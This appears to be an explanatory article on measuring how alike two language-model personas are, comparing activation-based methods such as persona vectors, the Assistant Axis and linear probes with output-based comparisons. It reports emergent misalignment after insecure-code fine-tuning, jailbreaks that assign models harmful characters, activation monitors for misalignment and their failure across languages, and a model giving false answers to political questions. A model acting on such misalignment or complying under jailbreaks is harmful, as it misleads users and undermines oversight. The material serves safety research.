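# Judging whether two model personas are alike: internal representations versus outputs

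## What is a model persona, and what would make two of them alike?

A large language model is a program that continues text, and the text it produces usually has a recognisable speaker. The most familiar is the polite, informative assistant behind a chatbot, but the same model can also write as a pirate, a sceptical reviewer or a con artist. Researchers call these characters personas, and they often need to know whether two of them are alike. A developer may want to know whether an assistant kept its character through the latest round of training. A regulator may want to know whether two companies' assistants would act the same way in an emergency that neither has faced. To find out, a researcher can compare directions in a model's internal state, whole patterns of internal states, or only the answers to a fixed list of questions.

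### How a language model produces a character

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of layers then updates this list, one layer after another; Llama 3 70B, a model from Meta, has 80 layers. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, describe each layer as an attention step, which brings in information from other positions in the text, followed by a small network, which works on the token's own numbers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's activations there. The list has thousands of entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a trait like rudeness may correspond to a direction in that space.

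After the last layer, the model converts the list into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. For a yes-or-no question, it might assign 0.8 to "yes", 0.15 to "no" and the rest to other tokens. These probabilities are its output distribution. To write a longer text, the program draws one token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

Developers first pre-train a model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Much of post-training is fine-tuning, which means further training on a smaller set of examples. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, the learned numbers that govern every computation, so its effect on character lasts from one conversation to the next. A system prompt is text that a developer places before the conversation, such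 as "You are a ruthless negotiator". It changes the model's activations but not its weights.

### Personas as profiles of dispositions

The word "persona" has no settled definition. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, point out that researchers use it interchangeably with trait, role and character. In their own experiments, they use it to mean a single behavioural disposition, such as being evil or humorous. Beckmann and Butlin use a stricter definition, in which personas are "stable, reidentifiable dispositional profiles" that an observer can interpret as characters with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits.

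The second definition suits questions of likeness better, because two characters can share one trait and little else. A flatterer and a con artist, for example, both agree with whatever you say. Here, a persona is a recognisable character that a model expresses, with fairly stable dispositions. A trait is one named disposition or value, such as honesty or power-seeking, that someone scores or trains.

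A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way if a certain kind of situation arises, whether or not it ever does. A model that would help a user forge a prescription has that disposition even if nobody asks. Dispositions are hard to measure from a transcript because it covers only the situations that came up. In an example from Beckmann and Butlin, an assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model in which the same character is induced more deeply does not. Someone who compared only their tone and vocabulary might judge the two alike. Beckmann and Butlin call the deeper profile a persona and the shallow one a role. They are less sure that models contain discrete personas with natural boundaries, and they describe the evidence as partial. We can judge likeness without settling that question, since likeness can come in degrees.

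*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers an account of where such profiles come from. In pre-training, a model learns a distribution over personas, because predicting text by and about many different people requires learning what they would say. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant. On this account, each training example, a prompt x with a desired answer y, is evidence about who the Assistant is. Hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y gain weight, and hypotheses that predict the opposite lose it. This resembles Bayes's rule, where the new weight of a hypothesis is proportional to its old weight times the probability it gave to y. The result is still a distribution, which the context of a conversation narrows further. Comparing two assistants under a single prompt therefore covers only a small part of the range of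 personas each can express.

Much of the support for this account comes from emergent misalignment, broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks answered with insecure code. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of selected questions, against 0% for the original. Marks and colleagues explain the result by what the training examples imply about their author: someone who slips security holes into a stranger's code is more likely than most to be malicious. A commenter on the persona selection model objected that this is hindsight, because most insecure code comes from careless programmers who mean well, so the same theory could have predicted no misalignment.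 A co-author replied that the training examples look deliberate, and pointed to a cleaner case in which a model trained to use archaic bird names began to answer as if it were living in the 19th century. The commenter conceded that the bird case is harder to explain away. It still seems fair to ask for predictions made in advance, both from this theory and from measures of likeness.

Two personas can also be alike in character without being the same individual with the same past. *The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) describes two engineers named Mara with identical public profiles, one of whom lived in Kyoto for three years while the other never visited Asia. It proves that an agent given only the shared profile can correctly answer, on average, at most half of the questions whose answers differ between the two histories. In a small pilot with two such pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude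 Opus 5 scored 0% on those questions when given a persona prompt and 87.5% to 100% when given the history.

The two Maras may be extremely alike in character. Beckmann and Butlin discuss the reverse case, Phineas Gage, a railroad worker whose personality changed radically after an iron rod passed through his skull. Most people would say that Gage was the same man afterwards with a different character. Measures of likeness concern only character, so a high score is no evidence of shared memories or a shared past.

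### Three comparisons

How much a researcher can measure depends on which models the two personas are in. Comparison is easiest when both are in one model, where every kind of measure applies. Both personas pass through the same weights, so the 500th number in the activations at layer 40 plays the same part for the pirate as for the assistant. A researcher can build a persona vector for each trait or role by taking a difference between average activations, then check whether two such vectors point the same way. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) worked in this setting in *The Assistant Axis*, where they had each of three open models play 275 roles and answer the same 240 questions in every role. Using the same questions matters because activations also carry the topic and syntax of a reply. If the pirate had answered questions about ships and the assistant questions about tax, part of the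 distance between them would have come from the difference in topic.

Comparing one persona before and after training is nearly as easy, but it assumes that the old coordinates largely survive. They should, because fine-tuning starts from the existing weights, but this isn't guaranteed. The evidence so far is encouraging: Lu and colleagues ran answers written by the post-trained version of Google's Gemma 2 27B through the base version and found that the main axes along which roles differ were nearly identical in the two. Both versions were given the same text, which makes agreement more likely, but two models with unrelated coordinates would still not have agreed.

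Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors from early checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots of its pre-training. They then added those vectors to the activations of the finished assistant while it wrote, a technique called steering. Vectors from as early as 0.22% of the way through pre-training still pushed the assistant towards the intended trait. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their counterparts at the end of pre-training. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions have a cosine very close to 0, so 0.3 is far above chance, but it still corresponds to an angle of more than 70 degrees. Two directions can evidently have much the same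 effect on a model even when their cosine similarity is low.

Personas are harder to compare when they come from unrelated models. Each model's training starts from random numbers, so the 500th activation in one model doesn't correspond to the 500th in another. The cosine between raw vectors from the two models is therefore meaningless, or undefined if the vectors have different numbers of entries. A few methods get around this.

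One way to compare the internal representations of two models is to fit a translation between them. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) describes a linear map, fitted by least squares, from one model's vocabulary space to another's. Steering vectors from the 1B and 3B versions of Llama 3 were mapped this way and applied to the 8B version, where in most cases they had a similar effect to the 8B version's own vectors. However, these models belong to one family, and the method depends on the two spaces already having similar geometry.

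Another way is to compare relations within each model instead of the raw vectors. Lu and colleagues found the main axis of variation among roles in each model, measured how closely each role aligned with it, and correlated these values between models, role by role. The correlation was above 0.92 for every pair of models. On the second axis, it was 0.89 between Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, but below 0.61 between Gemma and either of them. All three models seem to share the broad division between assistant-like and fantastical characters, but to agree less on finer distinctions. Representational similarity measures such as CKA and RSA extend the same idea to whole sets of inputs. They score how similarly two systems arrange the same items, without requiring shared axes.

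A researcher can compare the answers of any two models, even if their internal representations don't share coordinates, by giving both the same probe set, a fixed list of prompts. One way to measure the difference is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. This works even for models with different vocabularies, since they can still choose between options A and B. If a company hides its model's probabilities, the researcher can estimate them by sampling repeatedly. Someone who has only a model's public interface can make no other kind of comparison. Comparing answers also works equally well within one model or across a round of training.

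### Testing a measure of likeness

A score on any one of these measures does not settle whether two personas are alike. Two vectors may be close because both characters speak formally, and two sets of answers may match because the questions were so easy that any sensible character would answer them the same way. If a persona consists of dispositions, then two personas are alike when they would act alike across situations, including untested ones. A measure of likeness is therefore good to the extent that it predicts behaviour it was not computed from. Marks and colleagues reason this way about Anthropic's assistant Claude when they infer from its preference against answering harmful queries that it would also not want to be retrained to comply with them.

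To run the test, a researcher scores how alike many pairs of personas are using one body of material, then observes the same personas in other situations and checks whether the pairs that scored as alike also behave alike. The results are often reported with two statistics. The Spearman correlation is an ordinary correlation computed on ranks. It is 1 if two lists are in the same order, -1 if the order is reversed, and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

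Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, ran a test of this kind on behaviour alone. They fine-tuned five models to give unsafe advice on one topic, such as medicine, and counted how often each then gave unsafe advice on topics absent from the training, such as cooking or home repairs. They did the same for sycophancy, or excessive flattery and agreement. For each pair of topics the two rates fell close to a line:

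Φ⁻¹(rate on the new topic) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate on the trained topic)

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into the matching point on a standard normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 97.5% becomes about 1.96. The slope β measures how strongly the behaviour carries over. Mukherjee and colleagues then fitted the line without one of the models and used it to predict the model they had left out. The median R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, was 0.67 for unsafe advice and 0.94 for sycophancy. The sycophancy figure is less impressive than it looks, because sycophancy appeared on new topics at nearly the same rate as on the trained topic, so there was little to predict.

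The line sometimes failed for unsafe advice, which makes it the more informative case. OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16 from extreme sports to medicine, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other four models. The slope also depended on which layers were trained. From medicine to home repairs, it was 0.63 when Mukherjee and colleagues trained only the first three layers and 0.37 when they trained only the last three. So once the behaviour is well learned, two models can give dangerous medical advice equally often but differ in how often they give dangerous advice about wiring a socket. A measure computed only from their medical answers would give them the same score.

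## How are personas compared by directions in a model's activations?

Anyone who can run a model on their own hardware can record its activations while it speaks as each of two personas, then compare the recordings. Most work of this kind follows the method in *Persona Vectors* (Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi et al., 2025), which represents a trait or a role as a single direction in the model's activation space.

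### Building a persona vector

The recipe needs only the name of a trait and a short description. Wu and Henriksson (2026), in *Persona Matters*, followed it for seven traits, among them evil, sycophantic and humorous. The steps are:

1. Write five system prompts that call for the trait and five that call for its opposite. One of the prompts for humour asks for jokes and puns.
2. Have the model answer the same 20 questions under both kinds of prompt.
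3. Have a second language model score each answer from 0 to 100, once for the intended trait and once for coherence. Discard any answer that scores below 50 on either.
4. Run the remaining answers through the model, record the activations at every layer, and average them over the tokens of each answer.
5. Average the results over all the answers that show the trait, do the same for the opposite, and subtract the second average from the first.
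6. Choose one layer, in this case about halfway through the model.

At layer l, the persona vector for trait t is therefore

v(t, l) = mean of h(l) over answers that show t − mean of h(l) over answers that show the opposite

where h(l) is the average activation of one answer at that layer. Because both sets answer the same questions, the topic largely cancels, though perhaps imperfectly after step 3. If a model refuses to play evil on some questions, those questions survive on one side only.

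Researchers have varied this method. Base models have not learned to follow system prompts, so Moskvoretskii and colleagues described a character called Alex in the third person and asked what Alex would do in a situation. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) skipped the written answers and read the activation at the last token of the input, just before the model would begin its reply. *PERSONA* (2026) varied which language model writes the contrasting prompts and found that larger models brought only incremental improvements.

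The choice of layer can matter a lot. Beckmann and Butlin report that steering works best in a narrow band of central layers and has almost no effect in late ones. Nghiem and colleagues therefore tried steering at several layers and kept one where it changed the text strongly without making it incoherent. A vector from a late layer might still distinguish two personas, since they are about to write different words, but it would be little help in explaining what produces the difference.

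### Cosine, projection and the baseline

The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b is

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

where a · b multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, and |a| is the length of a. Cosine ignores length, so a mildly rude persona and a viciously rude one can have a cosine of 1. Projection keeps the amount:

projection of a on v = (a · v) / |v|

The dot product a·v divided by |v| measures how far the activation a extends in the direction of the persona vector v. Some researchers divide by |v|² instead, which expresses the result in multiples of v and makes different traits easier to compare.

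A researcher can compare whole personas by projecting both onto the same set of trait vectors and comparing the two lists of numbers. The numbers in each list are not independent. Nghiem and colleagues extracted directions for seven traits and found cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 between desirable traits, such as honesty, and undesirable ones, such as power-seeking. A persona that moves along one direction will therefore seem to move along the others too.

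Cosines also depend on the baseline, meaning the activation that the researcher subtracts before comparing. Activations contain a large component that stays much the same whichever persona is speaking. Suppose, in two dimensions, that a model's neutral activation is (10, 0) and that two personas have activations of (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their raw cosine is

(10 × 10 + 1 × (−1)) / (√101 × √101) = 99/101 ≈ 0.98

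which makes them look almost identical. After subtraction of the neutral activation, they become (0, 1) and (0, −1), and their cosine is −1. They depart from neutral in exactly opposite directions, but the shared 10 hid this.

A badly chosen baseline can be as misleading as no baseline. With a third persona at (10, −3) as the baseline, the same two personas become (0, 4) and (0, 2), and their cosine is 1. So a cosine between two personas means little unless we know the baseline. The difference between their projections onto a direction is a safer measure, because subtracting the same baseline from both personas doesn't change it. Projected onto (0, 1), the two personas differ by 2 in all three cases.

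The problem also occurs in real models. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) describes 24 copies of the open model Qwen3-8B-Base, each fine-tuned towards a different trait. Each copy's vector is the average shift in its activations from the base model on 50 neutral prompts. All 276 cosines between these vectors are positive, even for traits as opposed as caring for humans and acquiring resources. Much of this similarity comes from a direction that all the copies share, apparently a result of fine-tuning in general. Each vector's component along that direction is about 52% of its length, so two vectors with nothing else in common would have a cosine of about 0.52 × 0.52, or 0.27. Removing the shared direction didn't fully solve the problem, because supposedly opposite traits were still no more opposed than random pairs.

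### Do projections predict what a persona does?

Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025), in *Neural Transparency*, tried to predict a chatbot's traits from its system prompt, before it had written anything. They had Claude Haiku write 25 prompts per trait, each calling for the trait at a level from 1 to 5. They gave each prompt to Llama 3.2 3B and projected the activation at its last token onto that trait's persona vector. The fit between requested level and projection had an R² of 0.73 to 0.90 for five traits, including empathy and toxicity. It was weaker for sycophancy and encouragement, at 0.56 to 0.57, and weakest for hallucination, at 0.34. The team suspects that hallucination is hard to elicit on demand, which would produce a poor vector.

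*Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026), by the same team, reports better results with a larger model, Llama 3.1 8B. Using ten levels and 100 prompts per trait, the team found an R² of at least 0.90 for all six traits tested, including sycophancy.

These figures probably overstate how well the method works. The projections were used to predict the level requested in the prompt, and nobody scored the replies, so a projection could track the request perfectly while the model ignored it. In the later study, three people rated a sample of 60 prompts rather than the replies, and their ratings were within about one point of the intended level on average. In both studies, the team chose the layer that gave the best fit on the same data used to calculate these figures. The earlier study also found that shorter prompts produced larger scores for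 the same meaning, so two equally empathetic personas could score differently because one developer wrote a longer prompt.

When a trait comes from fine-tuning rather than a prompt, a researcher has to look for it in the model's activations on ordinary text. Beckmann and Butlin explain that persona vectors from the original model might still work because fine-tuning can, in effect, teach a model to add a constant vector to its activations. If that constant vector lies along a persona vector, fine-tuning does the same thing as steering. They cite Chen and colleagues as showing that persona vectors predict the personality shifts from narrow fine-tuning.

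Nghiem and colleagues tested whether movement along trait directions predicts how often a fine-tuned model gives misaligned answers. They took their seven trait directions from four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then fine-tuned those models on datasets from research on emergent misalignment. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts and recorded how far the average activation had moved along each direction. They fitted a statistical model on four of the datasets to predict the rate of misaligned answers from these movements, then used it to predict the rate for three others. They counted a snapshot as dangerous if more than 6% of its answers were misaligned. Across 468 snapshots, the statistical model missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flagged 2.0% of the rest, with an AUC of 0.989.

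The comparison needed the whole profile to work well. Two Llama runs had moved about equally far along the main axis of drift, yet one gave misaligned answers 4.0% of the time and the other 29.2%. Cosine similarity would have helped little in Llama and Gemma, because harmless training on maths problems moved their activations in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, and only the distance differed.

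The predictor was also trained on measured behaviour. Its success shows that the projections contain information about the danger, but a researcher couldn't have identified the danger from them without that calibration. When Nghiem and colleagues trained all the weights instead of small add-on matrices, the activations moved most of the way within ten steps, and distance no longer indicated how far the misalignment had progressed. Researchers may also have to redo the calibration for each model, since *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found no general misalignment direction that transfers between fine-tuned models.

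### The Assistant Axis

Trait vectors describe a persona one property at a time. Lu and colleagues instead mapped whole characters together, using the 275 roles and 240 questions mentioned earlier. Their three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, each answered every question under five system prompts per role, giving 1,200 answers per role. A judge separated answers that fully played the role from those where the model still called itself an AI. The two kinds of answer got separate vectors for each role, so each model had between 377 and 463 vectors.

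A role vector in this study is the average activation over a role's answers, with no opposite subtracted because a role like librarian has no obvious one. Lu and colleagues subtracted a baseline, the average of all the role vectors, from each vector. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction with the most remaining variation, and so on. Explaining 70% of the variance took 4 components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, which is very few for a space with thousands of dimensions. The components explained less of the variance in ordinary conversation, only 19.4% to 33.6% on 18,777 assistant replies from a chat dataset. The rest probably reflects topic and syntax.

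The first component has bards, ghosts and leviathans at one end and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default assistant is almost at the end of the evaluator side, within 3% of the full range of roles. On each of the next nine components, it is in the middle. Lu and colleagues therefore defined an Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default assistant minus the average over all fully played roles. Its cosine with the first component is above 0.71 at the middle layer of every model. They recommend this definition over the first component because that component might reflect some other difference between roles in another model.

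Steering supports this reading of the axis. Pushing Qwen's activations away from the assistant end while it played an economist produced a claim to have been born in São Paulo. All three models gave fewer harmful answers to jailbreaks when pushed towards the assistant end. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, in this case by assigning it a harmful character.

The role-by-role correlations between models described earlier use each role's loading, which is the cosine between the role's vector and a component of the same model. These correlations are above 0.92 on the first component, but by the third, Qwen and Llama correlate at only 0.56, and Gemma's component is nearly unrelated to either. Lu and colleagues tentatively read Qwen's third component as running from empathetic to blunt, Llama's from passionate to robotic, and Gemma's from solitary to relational.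 We could therefore say with some confidence that personas in two of these models are similarly assistant-like, but to say that they are similarly blunt, we would need to extract a vector for bluntness in each model.

These components depend on the list of roles, because the analysis can only find variation that the list contains. Lu and colleagues think their list is probably incomplete. But when they repeated the procedure with 240 traits instead of roles, the first component again separated traits one would expect of an assistant (conscientious, methodical, calm) from traits one wouldn't (flippant, mercurial, bitter).

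They also checked the axis against behaviour in a new situation. A model first played one of the 275 roles while answering a harmless question, and then received a harmful request. The further its first answer lay from the assistant end, the more often it complied. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for roughly 15% to 27% of the variation in compliance. Much of the rest depends on which character the model has moved towards. For example, a demon complies more often than an angel, although both are about equally far from the assistant.

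A persona's position also changes during a conversation. In simulated chats of up to 15 turns, the models stayed near the assistant end when the topic was coding and drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. The user's latest message predicted where the next reply would fall, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77. Two assistants could therefore look different only because one had more therapy-like conversations, so a fair comparison needs the same messages for both.

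### From pre-training to the finished assistant

Persona vectors seem to settle early in pre-training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues found the first usable vectors in OLMo-3 0.22% of the way through pre-training. From then on, the vectors' cosine similarity to the final pre-training vectors rises steadily, with most of the change coming early. The directions may exist before the 0.22% point, but this method can't extract them until the model writes coherently enough to play a character.

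Traits develop at different rates. The evil vector steers about as strongly after 12 billion tokens as at any later point, while the humour vector barely works by the end of pre-training. What a vector represents can also change. Moskvoretskii and colleagues had a model label the motives in the evil answers and found that sadism became more common early in training. Some of the distance between an early evil vector and a late one may therefore reflect a real difference in the kind of evil they represent.

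A direction can persist through training while its effect on the model weakens. Vectors for evil and sycophancy had less influence on OLMo-3 after the post-training stage that uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers. In Apertus-8B, a multilingual open model, vectors from the earliest available snapshot generally still steered the finished assistant, but evil vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on it.

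Lu and colleagues' comparison of Gemma before and after post-training supports the same conclusion. The cosines between the two versions' first three components were 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83. They also report cosines above 0.99 between vectors for the same role, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because they average activations to get a role vector without subtracting a baseline. Most of the agreement could therefore come from the component that all roles share, as it does for the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1).

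### The assistant in 31 languages

The direction for a model's Assistant persona can also differ between languages. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, extracted an Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B in each of 31 languages, using translations of 30 roles and 50 questions. The cosine similarity between each language's axis and the English one ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743.

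Noise explains little of this difference. The cosine between two independent runs was 0.969 in English and 0.886 in Swahili. If the noise in each run is independent, we can correct for it by dividing the English-Swahili cosine of 0.378 by the square root of 0.969 × 0.886, which raises it only to about 0.41. Bad translations are harder to rule out, because GPT-5.6 Sol translated everything and no native speaker checked its work.

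Languages with more text on the web tend to have axes closer to the English one. The Spearman correlation between a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, and the cosine similarity between its axis and the English one was 0.774. The pattern also appeared in Gemma (0.834) and, less strongly, in Llama (0.482). Yoo and colleagues found the same pattern when they instead built assistant vectors in Qwen with a version of Chen and colleagues' method.

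Although Chinese has plenty of text, its axis has a cosine of only 0.621 with the English axis, the lowest of any high-resource language, and is the longest of all 31. Yoo and colleagues suggest that the Chinese assistant may have an extra component of rule-following, since Qwen models decline or falsely answer politically sensitive questions in Chinese. They could not test this because they had no access to the training data.

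Behaviour differed much less than one might expect from the angles. Yoo and colleagues gave the model harmful requests in nine languages, together with a jailbreak that assigns it an amoral character, and steered it away from the assistant end of the axis. Steering along each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful assistance by 2.1 percentage points more than steering along the English axis.

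Position along the axis may matter more in practice. Lu and colleagues proposed a safeguard that pushes activations back whenever they fall below a threshold on the Assistant Axis. When the threshold is set for English, the default assistant falls below it in all 30 other languages. A monitor calibrated on English would therefore flag an ordinary Swahili-speaking assistant as having drifted out of character.

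## Do personas that lie close together in activation space behave alike?

In the comparison of languages, steering along very different assistant axes had nearly the same effect on behaviour, which is one reason to doubt that distance in activation space tracks behaviour. But that comparison covered only versions of a single persona. A general test needs many personas, a distance between any two of them, and a separate measure of each one's behaviour. Xu, Xu and Wu (2026) ran such a test in *PersonaManifold*, using about 2,000 personas in three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Closer personas tended to behave more alike, but the usual distances predicted this similarity only weakly.

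### Which of two personas behaves more like a third?

About 1,500 of the personas are short descriptions of invented people, such as a paediatrician who avoids conflict. The other 500 are literary characters. Each model answered 40 questions as every persona, including one about what it would do if it found an envelope of cash in an empty hotel hallway. Xu and colleagues took the activation at the last token of each answer, subtracted the activation for the same question with no persona, and averaged the results to get one point per persona.

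They measured behaviour with 150 other questions, about things like moral choices, financial risks and giving a friend bad feedback. The persona picked from a list of actions in 48 of them and answered freely in the other 102. The behavioural distance between two personas is weighted one-third on the actions they picked and two-thirds on their free answers, which a separate model converted into vectors for comparison.

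Xu and colleagues used these distances to build 10,000 triplets. Each contains an anchor persona, a match that behaves much like it, and a contrast that behaves very differently. A measure of distance between activations is correct on a triplet if the match is closer to the anchor than the contrast is. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Distance between activations | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
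|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 61.5% | 61.0% | 60.1% |
| Straight line (Euclidean) | 62.1% | 61.5% | 60.8% |
| Straight line, rescaled by variance (Mahalanobis) | 64.3% | 63.9% | 63.0% |
| Along the curved surface (geodesic) | 68.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |

Cosine, the most common measure in this field, is wrong almost four times in ten.

### Distance along a curved surface

The best measure in the table treats the personas as points on a curved surface, like cities on a globe. The straight line from London to Tokyo runs through the Earth, so its length says little about the journey. The procedure has four steps:

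1. For each persona, find its nearest neighbours and work out the directions in which they vary most.
2. Give every direction a price. Steps are cheap in directions where the neighbours vary a lot and expensive where they hardly vary.
3. Link each persona to its nearest neighbours, about 110 of them in Llama, and use the prices to give each link a length.
4. Take the distance between two personas to be the length of the shortest route along the links.

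The length of a step is

length = √(s₁²/λ₁ + s₂²/λ₂ + ...)

where s₁ is how far the step goes in direction 1 and λ₁ is the variance of the neighbours in that direction. If the variance is 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a step of 2 has a length of 1 in the first direction and 2 in the other.

A route along the links passes only through activations that some persona produces, whereas a straight line may cross a region that no persona occupies. This difference matters most for unusual characters. On Llama, using routes instead of straight lines raised the score for fictional characters from 60.8% to 69.1%, and for professionals from 63.5% to 68.8%. For the quarter of pairs whose route is longest relative to the straight line, the score rose from 58.9% to 70.6%. For pairs whose route is nearly straight, it rose by only 1.4 points.

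Steering gives some independent support. Xu and colleagues steered models to points partway between two personas, and three people rated how natural the resulting characters seemed on a scale from 1 to 5. When the route between the personas was strongly curved, characters from points along it scored 3.91, while those from points on the straight line scored 3.18. When the route was nearly straight, the scores were almost equal.

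Even so, the accuracy figures are probably too optimistic. The contrast in each triplet came from the 20% of personas that behave least like the anchor, and it had to be at least three times as far from the anchor as the match was. Most real comparisons are between personas that differ moderately, which should be harder. Xu and colleagues also used the same kind of triplet score to pick the layer, on 200 personas set aside for tuning. The choice of layer matters, since layers nearer the start or end of Llama gave 63.1% and 65.8%.

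Another concern is that free answers may give two characters similar vectors because they sound alike, even if they act differently. The forced choices avoid this problem. On those alone, Llama scored 60.2% with straight-line distances and 65.2% with distances along routes. Most of the improvement remains, but even the better measure is wrong about a third of the time.

Some of the errors may be in the labels, which would lower the scores of all the measures. Six psychology students judged 200 triplets from the answers and agreed with the label 86.1% of the time. When Xu and colleagues inspected 50 of the disagreements, the most common cause was that the match and the contrast were almost equally far from the anchor, which is odd because the three-to-one rule should have excluded such triplets.

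### Recognising a character with a linear probe

Cosine gives every dimension of the activations the same weight, whether or not it has anything to do with persona. A linear probe learns which ones matter. It is a simple classifier or regression that reads a property from activations, and to recognise personas it computes a score for each one:

score for persona c = w_c · h + b_c

Here h is the activation, and training sets the weights w_c and the constant b_c so that the right persona tends to get the highest score.

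In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on 30 hand-written characters. Three models played each character in 20 conversations of 15 turns. The team recorded the activation just before each reply and tried to identify the character in conversations held out of training. For the cosine method, they took a vote among the ten most similar activations from the training conversations. They scored every method by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

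| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 0.972 | 0.733 | 0.804 |
| Cosine neighbours, all dimensions | 0.771 | 0.556 | 0.574 |
| Cosine neighbours, 10 supervised dimensions | 0.909 | 0.661 | 0.709 |
| Cosine neighbours, 10 principal components | 0.749 | 0.519 | 0.537 |

The supervised dimensions are the ten directions that best summarise the 30 weight vectors of a trained probe. Restricting cosine similarity to these directions makes it work much better, while restricting it to the ten leading principal components makes it slightly worse.

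The reason is that principal components follow variance, whatever causes it. Suppose activations vary by 10 units with the topic of conversation and by 1 unit with the persona. If we keep only the first principal component, we keep the topic and lose the persona. A direction taken from the probe keeps the persona and discards the topic. Subtracting the average activation can make the cosine between persona vectors more informative, but here it changed the AUC by less than 0.005.

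This is consistent with the Assistant Axis, which also came from principal components. Lu and colleagues first averaged each role's activations over hundreds of answers to the same questions, which removed most of the variation from topic before they looked for components. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) also applies principal component analysis to persona vectors instead of raw activations, and the first component cleanly separates harmful personas from harmless ones. Probes on these components tended to transfer better between datasets on deception and sycophancy than probes on raw activations did, particularly where the raw-activation probes transferred poorly.

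Cosine similarity does not always do badly. On single sentences labelled with five levels of sentiment, the supervised dimensions gave no consistent improvement over it, although they did when the same models had to distinguish five emotions among the personas. Cosine may therefore do badly only on long, varied inputs like conversations. Characters also became harder to tell apart as conversations went on. Between the first turn and the fifteenth, the AUC within the supervised dimensions fell from 0.942 to 0.871 in Llama and from 0.734 to 0.675 in Mistral. Both drops exceed 0.03, the limit Sun and colleagues had set in advance for calling the AUC stable.

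However, recognising a character is a different task from judging whether two characters are alike. A probe could tell two characters apart by name even if they behaved identically. The test conversations used the same 30 character descriptions as the training conversations, so the probe could have relied on a name or a backstory detail. Sun and colleagues' results show that cosine misses information about who is speaking, but because they didn't measure behaviour, we can't tell whether that information would predict what the character does.

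In *K/V-Cache Interventions Dissociate Representation Alignment from Persona Expression*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) then examined the text produced for two of these characters, a terse emergency nurse and an anxious coding student. While Llama wrote as the nurse, they overwrote some layers of its K/V cache, the store of earlier computations that attention draws on, with the cache from a run as the student. Overwriting layers 1 to 8 made those layers closely match the student's, but the text contained almost none of the student's typical phrases. Overwriting layers 9 to 20 produced about as close a match in those layers, and the text contained 15.5 such phrases per 100 words.

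This was a small experiment, with one pair of characters and ten short replies per condition, but it suggests that a close match at the wrong layer may have no effect on behaviour.

### Probes that agree but point in different directions

Probes can also test whether two personas use the same internal mechanisms. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) did this for preferences in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They repeatedly offered Gemma 3 27B a choice between two tasks and used its choices to calculate a score for how much it liked each of 6,000 tasks. They then trained a linear probe to predict this score from the activation at the end of the request. On new tasks, the predicted and actual scores correlated at about 0.87.

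They repeated the procedure for six prompted personas, including a mathematician, a slacker who hates effort and an evil character who enjoys cruelty. Including the default assistant, this gave seven sets of preferences and seven probes. They then used each probe to predict the preferences of the other six personas from their activations. The mean correlation over the 42 combinations was about 0.44.

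A correlation like this could arise because two personas like the same tasks, so Gilg and colleagues compared it with the direct correlation between their preferences. The probe's correlation was higher in all 42 cases. In the most striking case, the evil persona's preferences correlate with the assistant's at −0.15, but the assistant's probe predicts them at +0.24. It seems that the two personas partly share an internal direction for "I would like to do this" but apply it to different tasks.

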